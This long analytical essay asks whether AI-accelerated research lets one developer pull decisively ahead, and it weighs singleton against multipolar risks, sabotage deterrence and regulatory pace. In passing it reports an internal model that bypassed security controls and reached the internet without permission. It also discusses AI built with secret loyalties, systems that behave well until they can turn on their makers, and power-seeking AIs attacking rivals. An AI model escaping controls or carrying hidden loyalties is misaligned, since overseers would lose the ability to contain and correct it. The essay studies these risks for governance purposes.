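The usual gap between internal and released models may be smaller. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user, reports that two of them scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher on Anthropic's index of capabilities than public models with the same dates. At Anthropic's recent rate of about 29 points a year, that is roughly three weeks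 of progress. Even three weeks could matter if the new models do much of the research, since the company can use them before anyone outside has seen them.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

A developer's lead would grow in time as well as in ideas if its AI sped up its research in a way that followers couldn't match. The most detailed evidence on such a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews with staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

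One of the main measures was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Since October 2025 the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused this. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but these were quick answers to informal polls, and a faster programmer doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

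METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. But because so much of the evidence was removed from the November report, outsiders have to take a good deal of METR's judgement on trust.

The public figures support a range of estimates. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's result varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4, but he does so by treating Mythos as a one-off jump from an unusually large training run, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).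 Anthropic credited human researchers with the gains it could identify behind that jump. METR's researchers reply that evidence they couldn't publish made them take the doubling more seriously.

Anthropic's own position changed during the autumn. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the two conditions:

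- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

In August Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold, but a day later it told investors that the company had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that these statements can both be true, because the announcement to investors rested on what Anthropic expected from future models. The announcement is a forecast by people with unusually good information, so it doesn't add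 a second measurement to METR's.

Even if Anthropic really had doubled its pace, that wouldn't show that it was pulling away. Suppose it starts three months ahead of a rival and then doubles its pace. If the rival never speeds up, it will be 15 months behind after a year. If the rival doubles its pace three months after Anthropic does, it will still be three months behind. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with other companies, in which case its acceleration would have brought the leaders closer together. A manager at Google also said in September that his company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

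An earlier acceleration in AI progress soon spread beyond one company. Epoch AI found that models trained to reason step by step improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of capability, but it found no acceleration on a fourth. OpenAI previewed one such model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, about four months later.

### The sceptics' case

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, in an argument summarised on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog. He argues that OpenAI's data suggest AI can automate only short pieces of research, and that each improvement should add less speed than the one before unless companies spend ever more on computing. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last. Their model of self-improvement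 suggests that good ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds newer data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He compares the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time with forecasts. At OpenAI, that length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests implied. He thinks this is because real work is messier than tests that a computer can mark.

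Naam and METR could both be right. METR's doubling is for well-defined tasks at Anthropic, while Naam mostly uses data about everyday work at other companies, because Anthropic has not published comparable figures. Anthropic may also have moved ahead of OpenAI in automating research, but we can't tell that from different measures at different companies.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved suddenly because it could practise on problems with answers that are easy to check. He expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, since it would think about ten times as fast and work around the clock. This is a good reason to expect much more labour, but a weaker one to expect progress to speed up equally, because researchers also need computers to run their experiments, and testing a new training method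 at full scale can take months.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates these issues by tracing a feedback loop in which better AI provides more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. METR's findings made him much more confident that better AI provides more labour. They also count against the strongest claims that computing power is a bottleneck, because extra labour seems to have doubled the pace without being held back by it. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs. He now expects AI to automate its own research sooner, but has raised his estimate of an intelligence explosion only moderately.

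If computing power does become the limit, a developer's lead will depend more on how many chips it controls. A follower can copy ideas and hire staff, but it can't get more chips that way.

Forecasters had expected less than a doubling by now. Before METR's report, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing power, would triple its pace by 2029. The median among forecasters with strong records was 8 percent. When asked to assume that AI could beat people at month-long, open-ended research projects, these forecasters raised their median to 18 percent and the experts hardly changed theirs, so both groups still thought a tripling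 unlikely.

### Why close scores don't settle it

Two developers can have nearly equal scores today even if one will soon be far ahead. Suppose each improvement to a developer's AI doubles its research effort, and the first takes 12 months.

If each further improvement needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third less than seven, and the tenth less than one. A follower that is always three months behind starts out a quarter of an improvement behind, but is about two and a half improvements behind when the leader finishes its tenth.

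Suppose instead that each improvement needs three times as much work as the last. The second then takes 18 months and the third 27. The same follower is again a quarter of an improvement behind at first, but only a twentieth of an improvement behind when the leader finishes its fifth. Each developer's test scores in month 12 would be the same in both scenarios.

METR's estimate doesn't distinguish between these futures either, because one doubling could be the first of a series or a single gain from giving researchers good assistants. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but the sceptics dispute that it will compound.

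Several observations over the next few years would be more informative than the latest scores:

| What to measure | If one developer is pulling away | If the others are keeping up |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a follower matches the leader's best internal model | Grows from one model to the next | Stays the same or shrinks |
| Time between equally large improvements at the leader, with computing power held constant | Shrinks repeatedly | Stays the same or grows |
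| Speed-up from AI at other companies | Much smaller than the leader's | Similar, after a short delay |
| Time for the leader's new methods to reach a rival | Longer than the leader needs for its next improvement | Shorter than that |

If the time between improvements shrank, that would be evidence of an intelligence explosion, but it wouldn't show that only one company was having one. The follower's delay bears most directly on whether rivals will still be able to compete, and measuring it would require running the same tests on several companies' unreleased models. METR's November assessment covered only Anthropic.

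## What remains of structural risk once one developer leads

If one developer pulls decisively ahead, competition should matter much less, because no rival is close enough to take the leader's customers or make it hurry. But competition doesn't end at once, because rivals may still be able to sabotage the leader.

### What a single dominant power could solve

Rival powers often do things that leave them all worse off. Suppose ten powers can each use a technology that gives its user a benefit of 3 but reduces every power's welfare by 1, including the user's. Each gains 2 by using it, whatever the others do. If all ten use it, each gains 3 and loses 10. A ban would help them all, but each would do better if it alone broke the ban. A power that ruled all ten territories would not use the technology, because it would bear the whole loss of 10 from each use and gain only 3.

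Bostrom's core argument for a singleton is that it can avoid problems caused by competition between powers. One of his examples in *What is a Singleton?* is the arms race, since a power with no possible enemies doesn't need to build a weapon before someone else does.

Bostrom takes the argument further in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). If some people or AI systems gave up everything that doesn't help them multiply, such as leisure, art and perhaps consciousness, they would come to outnumber everyone else, even if everyone else thought it a terrible way to live. A country that banned this way of life would shrink relative to countries that didn't. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could prevent this outcome, because the ban would have to hold everywhere. His worry is close to Critch's about the Production Web, so people who fear competition have some reason to welcome a single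 winner.

Bostrom doesn't claim that a singleton would be good. If a singleton goes wrong, no other power can limit the damage. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this in favour of a world with several powers, which is less exposed to any single failure, including an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on its makers. They also expect such a world to stay closer to the existing balance of power in the short term, which would leave more time for safety work.

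The example of the ten powers also assumes that the ruler cares about the losses. The ruler may not care if they fall on people whose work and taxes it no longer needs, as in gradual disempowerment.

### One supplier, many customers

A single leading developer would still have many customers, and those customers would compete. If ten banks rent their AI from the same company, a bank that keeps people in charge of lending can still lose business to one that doesn't. The Production Web scenario requires competing companies, but they could all use the same developer's AI.

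A developer with a decisive lead could stop this on its own. It could require human approval for every large loan, and the banks could not switch to another supplier. If there were ten comparable developers, a bank that disliked the rule could switch to one without it, so no developer could solve the problem alone. But the leading developer probably earns more when its customers automate more, which gives it a commercial reason not to slow the process down.

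### Spending a lead on safety

A leader can also afford to be more careful in its own work. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between teams. Anthropic put a similar idea into its safety policy in February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company promises to delay development and deployment as needed if two conditions hold:

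- It has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model. This means one that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons and AI itself.
- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one.

The delay ends when Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Even without a significant lead, the company promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them.

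Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The earlier policy started from strict safeguards, but Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it already let Anthropic relax them if a competitor was about to reach the same abilities without equivalent ones. The main change is that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if others adopt them or it has a clear lead.

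In the race model, any increase in the lead makes the leader somewhat safer until it reaches full safety, whereas Anthropic's policy requires no delay when its lead is small. Suppose Anthropic considers any lead above three months significant. It would not have to delay if it were two months ahead. If it were nine months ahead and its rivals kept up their pace, it would delay for up to six months and then resume, even if it still had no strong argument for safety.

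The promise is narrower still because it requires clear evidence. Rivals can keep their best models secret for months, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the condition applies. When it is unsure, it has no duty to delay. A policy that required a delay *unless* there was clear evidence of a close rival would be much stricter given the same facts.

The condition may rarely apply. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for faster research, which is meant to match its definition of a highly capable model. Its closest rivals were probably only a few months behind, in which case the promise to delay would not have applied. Anthropic could still pause, as it did for six weeks according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), because it states in its *Responsible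 Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

Critics doubt that any of these promises binds the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, wrote a post about it called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One reader objected that a company hasn't committed to a pause if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky argues that rigid promises about a fast-changing technology can force a company to do the wrong thing. Both points are fair, but the critic's matters more here because a company that felt less secure in its lead could rewrite the condition just when it was about to apply.

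Even a leader that wanted to wait might not have long enough, because developers' leads are measured in months. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes a wide gap between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to show convincingly that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards against people using its models to make weapons, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable work that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A nine-month lead could have run out in that time. Karnofsky also saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed thieves within about two years without pausing, potentially for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

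He doesn't regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem and opposes getting responsible developers to slow down alone, though he thinks a few developers far ahead of everyone else might slow down somewhat. His colleague Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company has more influence over other companies' safety practices, but that its being in front also speeds up the whole field. Amodei adds that Anthropic has several times given up substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If leading does speed up the field, some of the time a leader gains for safety is taken from everyone else.

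### Why rivals might attack the leader

When a lead is about to become decisive, other states have a reason to act while they still can. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect this to produce a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They present MAIM as a description of how states would deter one another and do not call for attacks.

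As the AI Safety Newsletter summarises the argument, a state that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and everyone's if it loses control. The rivals are in danger either way, so they would threaten to sabotage the project, and the threat alone might be enough to stop it. One developer's lead then becomes a dispute between governments, because the developer's data centres are on some state's territory.

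*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and model poisoning to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Its precedents include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. These cases show that states will sabotage a rival's nuclear programme, but none is a close precedent for sabotage between two nuclear superpowers at peace. Iran and North Korea were much weaker than the states that attacked them, and Germany was already at war with the Allies.

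Suppose a rival is deciding whether to attack the leader's project. It values the present balance of power at 1 and being dominated at 0. It thinks the leader has a probability q of winning decisively if nobody interferes, so waiting is worth 1 − q. An attack would certainly stop the project, but retaliation and other damage would leave the rival worse off by c, so attacking is worth 1 − c. The rival therefore attacks when q is greater than c. If c is 0.1 for covert sabotage, it attacks when it thinks the chance of defeat is above 10 percent. Because the decision depends on the rival's estimate of q, it may attack even if the leader is far from winning and doesn't want to dominate anyone.

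One objection to relying on this kind of deterrence is that it could start a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat physical attacks as a last resort, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that threatening them still risks military escalation. It also warns that covert sabotage may stop working as projects become better protected, leaving states with only ballistic missiles to threaten each other, which would be dangerously unstable. With better protection, the rival's loss from attacking in the calculation above might be 0.6 instead of 0.1. The rival would then wait to attack until it thought its chance of defeat was above 60 percent, but it would attack with missiles.

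Another difficulty is that, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and to sabotage it. Visibility depends heavily on takeoff speed. If a project needed three years and new power stations to go from human-level AI to superintelligence, its rivals could watch it and issue warnings. If it needed six weeks in existing data centres, they might learn of it only afterwards. A state that expected to miss the moment might attack much earlier on weaker evidence, or not at all. Deterrence is therefore probably less reliable in a fast takeoff than in a gradual one, and the fear that leads to attacks could be greater.

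Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival's lead became insurmountable. They think the right measures could make the impulse to sabotage the rival stabilising. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that the alternative to deterrence is peace, but it doesn't show that deterrence would hold, since fear of a rival's lead could also produce a series of badly judged attacks.

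### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use a similar argument against racing at all. They argue that the main reason for the United States to hurry to build superintelligence, that it would bring a decisive military advantage, also makes a race dangerous. If superintelligence would bring that advantage, rival states will know it too and may go to war before they lose. A race would also leave less time to make the system controllable, and victory would give whoever ran the project enough power to threaten the winner's own democracy.

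They call the situation a trust dilemma. Each state would prefer that both hold back, and races only because it fears that the other will. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, a race between them is worth 1, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. Racing alone is worth 4 if the winner keeps control of its AI and 0 if it doesn't. If the chance of keeping control is 50 percent, racing alone is worth only 2, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. If the chance is above 75 percent, racing alone is worth more than 3, so each state does best by racing, whatever the other does.

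These numbers are invented, but they show how much the argument relies on alignment being difficult. Better alignment would make the winner safer, but it might also remove the states' main selfish reason for restraint. The danger of war depends on the size of the lead. A leader that rivals can no longer reach has little to fear from sabotage, but it could still lose control of its system, and a few people could still end up with most of the power.

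### Who knows who is ahead

A leader would often not know how large its lead was. In the race model, this uncertainty makes a developer with a large lead less careful, because a rival might be close behind. Uncertainty could have a different effect if the rivals are AI systems deciding whether to attack one another.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study that case in *The Polarity Problem*. They imagine two power-seeking AI systems, one of which starts its takeoff later than the other. The first can permanently disable the second if the time it needs for an attack is shorter than the second's lag plus the time needed for a defence:

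attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the second AI finishes its takeoff 15 days after the first and needs three days to prepare a defence. If the first needs 30 days to prepare an attack, the defence is ready 12 days before the attack and both survive. If the lag is 60 days and the first needs only six days to prepare, it wins before the second has finished its takeoff.

Takeoff time doesn't appear in this condition because the model assumes it is the same for both systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that takeoff time has no causal effect on polarity, which is correct only if the other three times stay the same. An AI that becomes much more capable during a 15-day lag might need two days for its attack instead of 30, so a faster takeoff could still produce a single winner.

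In a later version of the model, each AI weighs its chance of success against the penalty for failure. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has reason not to attack, because its attack is less likely to succeed and it is more likely to need a defence of its own. Additional rivals also discourage attacks, because the attacker has to defeat every one of them. If it had an independent 90 percent chance of defeating each of five rivals, it would have only a 59 percent chance of defeating them all. A world with several leading systems might therefore continue to have several, even if any one of them could probably defeat any other. This assumes that they care a good deal about the penalty for failure, since the model predicts that they attack if there is none.

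### When a few people take everything

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let people seize power without the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help them. They point to three developments that would make a coup easier:

- A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that person alone.
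- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that other people, including armed forces, then use.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking, planning and designing weapons.

A decisive lead makes all three worse. If one company supplies nearly every ministry, a single hidden loyalty could reach them all, and nobody outside the company would have an equally capable AI with which to look for it or resist it. With several comparable developers, a plotter's AI would face others that did not share its loyalty. But competition can also help someone planning a coup, because fear of a foreign rival gives a government a reason to keep its project secret and to put AI in charge of weapons quickly.

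To address this danger, Anthropic's policy recommends that once AI can dramatically speed up research, every leading developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this recommendation alone, but it does plan to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. That might catch a disloyal engineer, but it would give less protection against whoever controls the AI that searches the logs.

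### Whether rivalry inside the leader is structural

Teams within a company that has no competitors still compete with each other for computers, and the team that finishes first may get them. Parts of a state compete too. In the 1950s the United States Army and Air Force each developed an intermediate-range missile, Jupiter and Thor, partly because neither service wanted the other to control the new weapon.

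Under a strict reading of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, a risk is structural only if it would not have fallen much had one agent behaved differently. Every bad decision has some incentive behind it, so if an incentive were enough to make a risk structural, the word would cover everything and nobody could disprove the claim that catastrophe comes mainly from structure.

Three examples show how the leading company might cause a disaster. In the first, each team hides warning signs because managers give computing power to whichever team reports the best results. Any other team leader would probably do the same, so the problem is structural. In the second, a founder secretly trains the AI to obey only him. Most other founders might not have done this, so it is misuse, although the lack of any check on him is a structural weakness. In the third, a patient and well-run team misunderstands how its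 AI works. Better incentives would not have helped, so the failure is technical.

Internal rivalry can be a structural risk, but it lends little support to the coordination-centred view, which is mainly about competition between developers or states. A treaty between the United States and China would do nothing about two departments competing for computers. The remedy is ordinary management and outside inspection, which are easier to arrange than a treaty if whoever runs the company wants them. Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be able to stop threats to its supremacy from inside as well as outside, so a leading company whose factions could overthrow one another is not yet a singleton.

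### One superintelligence or many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer with many superintelligences than with one. Suppose each has an independent 10 percent chance of sharing human values. With only one, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. With 20, the chance that at least one shares human values is 88 percent. In a large population, about a tenth would share them, and people might survive by joining a coalition with those systems, much as small states gain influence through alliances.

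Similar arithmetic gave the opposite result in the *Intelligence Rising* games, where every extra system added another chance of disaster. Which result applies depends on whether one aligned system is enough to protect people or one misaligned system is enough to kill them. If the threat is an engineered virus, it seems more likely that one misaligned system is enough. In a long struggle over property and law, having a tenth of the systems aligned might help people a great deal.

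The 88 percent figure holds only if each system's alignment is independent of the others'. If 20 developers use the same training method and it has a hidden flaw, all 20 systems may be misaligned for the same reason. Such shared misalignment is even more likely with a single leading developer, since its many AI systems could be copies of one model. Treating those copies as independent would give people a false sense of security.

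Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a long war between AI systems could kill human bystanders, and that if such wars were likely enough, taking the risk of relying on a single system might be safer. The systems might also cooperate in ways that harm people, as they do in *AI 2027*. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many systems, and the case for this is strongest if alignment failures are independent and wars are rare.

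The table compares the main dangers at each stage, assuming that the single leader is one developer with no close rival.

| Stage | One leader | Several comparable developers |
|---|---|---|
| Building advanced AI | Less reason to skip tests, unless the leader fears a rival it can't see; teams inside compete for resources | Each may skip tests because the others might |
| Before a lead becomes decisive | Other states may sabotage or attack the project | Less reason for a pre-emptive attack while nobody seems about to win |
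| Deployment | Customers still compete to remove people, but the leader could set limits | Customers can switch to a developer with fewer limits |
| After takeoff | One failure affects everyone; a few people may seize power; nobody outside can correct mistakes | War between powers or AI systems; competition may squeeze people out; any one unsafe system may be enough for disaster |
| At every stage | The AI may be misaligned | Many AI systems may share the same flaw |

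## Whether institutions can decide at the pace of AI progress

A limit on a leading company, or a binding agreement between rivals, usually needs a government to enforce it. Governments often take several years to pass and enforce a law. In a takeoff lasting a few years or less, a law could take effect after companies had made the decisions it was meant to govern.

### Why decisions fall behind technology

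*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, describes one reason institutions can fall behind technology. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, so many businesses and habits depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. The legal scholar Gary Marchant later popularised the term "pacing problem" to describe another reason, which is that technology develops ever faster while legislatures, regulators and courts do not speed up. Some rules then go out of date, and some new activities have no rules.

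A parliament that could pass a law overnight would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it wouldn't know what to put in the law. Speed is a separate problem, since a parliament could know exactly what to write and still be too slow.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but couldn't say exactly how the danger would appear or how to test for it. It therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. By 2026 he thought that the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft, but that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. He compares Congress to Treebeard, the slow talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Waiting for evidence was reasonable, but it used up time that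 Congress would need later.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) predicts that AI will widen the gap between the pace of technological change and the pace of institutional decisions, through what it calls asymmetric acceleration. AI that can do research might produce a century of technological progress in a few years, but people would not deliberate and negotiate that much faster.

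The history of nuclear weapons illustrates the problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, twenty-five years after the bombing of Hiroshima. If weapons technology had developed ten times as fast, the world would have reached the arsenals of 1970 in two and a half years. Diplomats took longer than that, nearly three years, just to get from the first American and Soviet drafts of the treaty to a text that countries could sign.

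MacAskill and Moorhouse think that an intelligence explosion would bring many such decisions in quick succession, and that people couldn't always leave them to future AI systems. Some decisions would come up before anyone had an AI good enough to help, and some opportunities would disappear early.

### How long laws take

The European Union's AI Act took more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. Some of its other requirements have not yet taken effect.

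| Stage | Date | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| Parliament and member states agree on its content | December 2023 | 32 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Bans on certain uses apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 |
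| Duties apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| Duties apply to high-risk AI in products already under EU safety law | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 87 |

The slowness had one benefit. The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their purpose and had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added some after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 19 months after the proposal. If the EU had finished the Act in 18 months, the Act would have had no rules for the systems that now cause the most concern. Legislating faster would have reduced the lag between law and technology that Marchant describes, but it would have worsened Collingridge's problem of having to regulate a technology before its effects are known.

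The EU can also act quickly. It proposed and passed the postponement of the high-risk duties in about eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026. Lawmakers wanted to give companies more time because the technical standards they needed were not ready, and had to act before August, when the first of those duties would otherwise have applied.

New York's legislature, by contrast, took only three months, from March to June 2025, to pass the RAISE Act, which makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The governor signed it in December, after negotiating changes, and it takes effect in January 2027, 22 months after legislators introduced it.

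One can compare these periods with progress in AI by using its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR found that this doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and several later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. The 24 months from the AI Act's entry into force to the start of enforcement over general-purpose models would contain six doublings at the faster rate:

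2^(24/4) = 2⁶ = 64

At the slower rate they would contain about 3.4 doublings:

2^(24/7) ≈ 11

A developer whose best system could do one-hour tasks when the Act entered into force would therefore have one that could do tasks of 11 to 64 hours (up to eight working days) when enforcement began.

| Period | Months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
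| AI Act: entry into force to enforcement over general-purpose models | 24 | 11 times | 64 times |
| AI Act: postponement of duties on high-risk uses | 16 | 5 times | 16 times |
| RAISE Act: introduction to taking effect | 22 | 9 times | 45 times |

These factors measure how much the systems changed, which doesn't show how badly the laws fit them. A duty to report serious incidents makes as much sense for a system that works alone for a week as for one that works for an hour. A rule that relied on a person checking each answer would become outdated much faster, because people can't check a week's work in a few minutes. Naam's data also suggest that everyday work has changed less than such tests imply.

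### Fast decisions in 2026

AI companies can act much faster than legislatures. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model bypassed security controls and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so the pause had no fixed end.

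Anthropic had a different reason for its six-week delay, which was to protect its next model's weights better and improve the model's alignment. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January. It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*).

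Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the state of the art and using it for research meant to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had asked for something broader in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said the statement helped create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. That can be valuable in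 a trust dilemma, but a company can know what a rival's staff want without knowing what the rival will do.

Governments also moved quickly, but on smaller measures. In September the United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. A hotline could help calm a crisis like the one in Critch's Flash War, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

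### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders each published proposals for rules that would bind all the leading developers. Amodei wants legislation based on five principles:

- Companies would assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test each model, and the government could block its release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
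- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
- A company that trained a significantly more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models' capabilities. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- Authorities could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

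The 60-to-90-day wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, where each AI builds its successor without people understanding or taking part. The proposal leaves an agency to decide which capability levels should trigger the fifth principle. Amodei (2026) had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

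In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises their two principles: the limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman want limits because they think people could lose control even of a perfectly aligned system. Kulveit and colleagues fear much the same but emphasise competition more.

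OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is precise, but it depends on the test text, so every company would have to use the same text and none could have trained its models on it. Because perplexity reflects general ability, it might also miss a sudden improvement in a narrow skill such as hacking, which is a reason to combine it with other tests, as OpenAI proposes.

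### Restraint that each company can reverse

For companies to coordinate, each must have reason to believe that the others are holding back and will continue to. Several companies can be careful in the same autumn without having such a reason, and the measures of 2026 mostly don't provide one.

| Measure | Binds other developers? | Who can check it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | No | Mainly OpenAI | OpenAI |
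| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | No | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Evaluators inside companies | No, though OpenAI followed Anthropic | The evaluators, if they get enough access | Each company |
| US–China hotline and talks | No | Both governments | Either government |
| The proposals of 30 November, if they became law | Yes, in the United States | Regulators | Legislators |

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training run begin. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a competitor can't use a prospectus to check each week whether the run has started.

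OpenAI faces the same difficulty. It says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". It has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, although the figures are commercially sensitive. This is a modest step towards coordination, because it gives competitors useful information and they could respond by sharing their own.

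Anthropic had begun to limit recursive self-improvement, but the technique was helping Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals, go faster. A day before the two essays appeared, the *Financial Times* reported that the new head of Google DeepMind had partly credited it for more capable Gemini models and quicker releases, according to 凤凰网's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), a Chinese news report.

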